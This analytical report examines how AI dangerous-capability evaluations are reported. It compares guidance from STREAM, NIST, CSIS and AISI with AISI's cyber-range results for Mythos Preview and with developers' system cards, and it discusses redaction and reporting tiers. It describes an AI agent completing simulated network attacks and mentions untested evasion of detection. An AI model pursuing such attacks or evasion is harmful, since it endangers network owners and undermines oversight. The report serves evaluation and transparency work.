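| Actor | Skills, money and access, and roughly how many such people there are | CSIS, STREAM, NIST (only NIST asks how many) |
| Baseline | What the same actor achieves with existing tools | CSIS, NIST; STREAM asks for a human or other comparison |
| Model and safeguards | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | STREAM |
| Runs and successes | Both counts for each task, with an interval | STREAM asks for runs, average scores and uncertainty |
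| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, money and time | AISI; STREAM in part |
| Cost per success | The cost of all runs divided by the successes | None, though AISI recommends the measure to evaluators |
| Human help | What people did before and during the runs | CSIS |
| Defences absent | Protections that a real target would have | None by name; STREAM and NIST ask for limitations in general |
| Inputs still needed | Types of access, material or skill that the test supplied | CSIS, NIST |
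| Second chances | Whether an attacker could try again after failing | None |
| What would change the conclusion | A result, named before the test | STREAM |

Cost, defences and the chance to retry after a failure matter a great deal in cyber security but much less for written questions about biology, which may be why STREAM leaves them out. Evaluators can easily overlook retries because they can always restart a test, whereas a single failure may end a real attacker's campaign. They can't know how every target would react, but they can state which kind of attacker their headline figure applies to.

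The last item does the most to protect readers from wishful interpretation. In one of STREAM's invented examples, evaluators state in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, and that a higher score would call for more testing. Similarly, an institute that believes an agent completes an attack less than half the time could announce before testing that at least nine successes in ten runs would count as refuting that belief. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at least nine times in only about 1% of such tests, and at least eight times in about 5%.

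### AISI's report on Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview as a short web page in April 2026. Here is how its account of "The Last Ones" compares with the table.

| Item | What AISI gave |
|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who can direct the model and give it network access; no skill level or funds |
| Baseline | About 20 hours for a human, and older models' scores; nothing on a person using older tools |
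| Model and safeguards | The model's name; not the saved version or the safeguards |
| Runs and successes | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps; no interval for the success rate |
| Budget | 100 million tokens, with performance still rising |
| Cost per success | Missing |
| Human help | Instructions and network access beforehand; no mention of help during runs |
| Defences absent | No active defenders, no defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts |
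| Inputs still needed | Access to the network; nothing else |
| Second chances | Missing |
| What would change the conclusion | Plans for tests on defended networks, but no result named in advance |

AISI did best at reporting absent defences, which none of the guidance explicitly calls for, and it limited its conclusions accordingly. It also gave both numbers behind the success rate, 3 out of 10, so readers can work out how uncertain the rate is, which they couldn't do from "30%" alone.

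Without a reported price, others had to guess, and their guess determined whether the model or a human expert looked cheaper. By December, the published results for the harder Zero Energy range included the cost of a run.

AISI did not name the version of Mythos Preview in its first report, so readers cannot tell whether it tested the version that was released. AISI credited the later success on the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", to a newer version, but Epoch AI lists that success under the version that Anthropic had given to selected organisations on 7 April. If Epoch AI is right, AISI's first report may have described a weaker model than the one already in use, and anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the released model.

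Epoch AI couldn't use the "Cooling Tower" success in its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. Anyone combining results needs figures like this as well as the headline number, which may be all that most readers want.

AISI could have covered most of the gaps in a few sentences. It could have written, for example, that a named version of the model, starting with access to one undefended network, completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 7% to 65%) at a stated cost per run. It could have added that the result assumes an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, and that nobody had yet tested whether the model could avoid detection.

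### Developers' system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, also called model cards or model reports. The closest examination of these cards is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which graded three from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The cards predate STREAM, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

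OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The best result for any single test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19. Each company could have improved its card by including useful information of a kind that another had published. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

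On the items in the table, the o3 card gave a baseline for the virology test but no measure of uncertainty. It also did not fully describe how OpenAI had drawn out the model's performance, or state any result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The other two cards lacked these last two items as well.

The o3 card also shows that an unexplained choice of test format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format, but a reader of the card would still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. The easier version may have left no room for a higher score.

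According to Epoch AI's June 2026 record, OpenAI's newer cards give the number of runs on its cyber ranges but not the number that succeeded. Without that, readers can't calculate a range's success rate or cost per success, even though OpenAI must have counted the successes to know that there was at least one.

An evaluation report should describe the tests in detail and state which results would lead to action. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies disclose. For one Anthropic model, it lists 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and a description of the tools the model had. But it notes that Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber risk, so readers couldn't tell how well the model would have had to do for Anthropic to respond differently.

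METR, an outside evaluator, judged Claude Mythos 5.2's AI research ability for Anthropic's autumn 2026 card on the model. It acknowledged that its evidence was limited and concluded that the model was a "substantial step" above an earlier one. Readers can't convert that conclusion into a success rate or a price.

### Reporting without instructing

Most items in the table are counts, limits and prices, which do not help anyone carry out an attack. The inputs still needed are more sensitive, because a precise description could tell an attacker what to obtain. A report can avoid this by naming only the category of input, as in "the attacker must first get into the network" or "the test supplied an equipped laboratory". Such statements explain why millions of users may be unable to repeat a success, without helping them obtain what is missing.

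Whether to publish the cost per success is harder to judge. Reporting that an attack costs less than $200 could attract people who had assumed they couldn't afford it, which STREAM calls an attention hazard. A broad band such as "under $1,000" would be nearly as informative to a hospital's security team, but would make it harder to track how quickly the cost is falling.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biology tests by audience. The public can see the main findings, the study's limitations and results on public benchmarks. Fully specified threat models and in-depth methods go only to trusted networks, and the model's specific weaknesses stay private. The Forum allows the tier to change depending on the results.

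If companies withheld the whole threat model, the public wouldn't know the actor or the missing inputs, the details it most needs to judge whether a success could scale. Companies don't need to withhold that much. STREAM's minimum is the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI abilities involved. Its sample text describes the actor as a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. This is enough for a reader to ask how many such groups exist, without helping those groups.

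When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement instead. The statement is more credible if the company can't edit it. When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own assessment or statement alongside the company's report so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also corrects its reports if it finds errors or changes its mind.

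METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, tested how far such review can go. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

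Readers still learned that an outside organisation had seen the evidence, what it concluded, and that the redactions removed the strongest part of the case. METR also criticised the company despite its access, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers can't check whether the same evidence would also fit a speed-up of one and a half times, or of three. Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as its threshold for AI research, so an error of that size could matter.

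Anthropic's reason for the redactions was competition between developers, not the risk of giving attackers instructions. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from rival companies, but not from a second reviewer who doesn't develop models. If two reviewers independently reached similar estimates, the public would have better grounds for confidence than one reviewer can provide, and no more of the data would have to be released.

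A redaction also needs a short explanation. The reviewer can state which items in the table are missing, who decided to remove them, and whether the conclusion depends on them. Most importantly, the reviewer can state whether the hidden evidence suggests a greater or smaller danger than the published evidence does.
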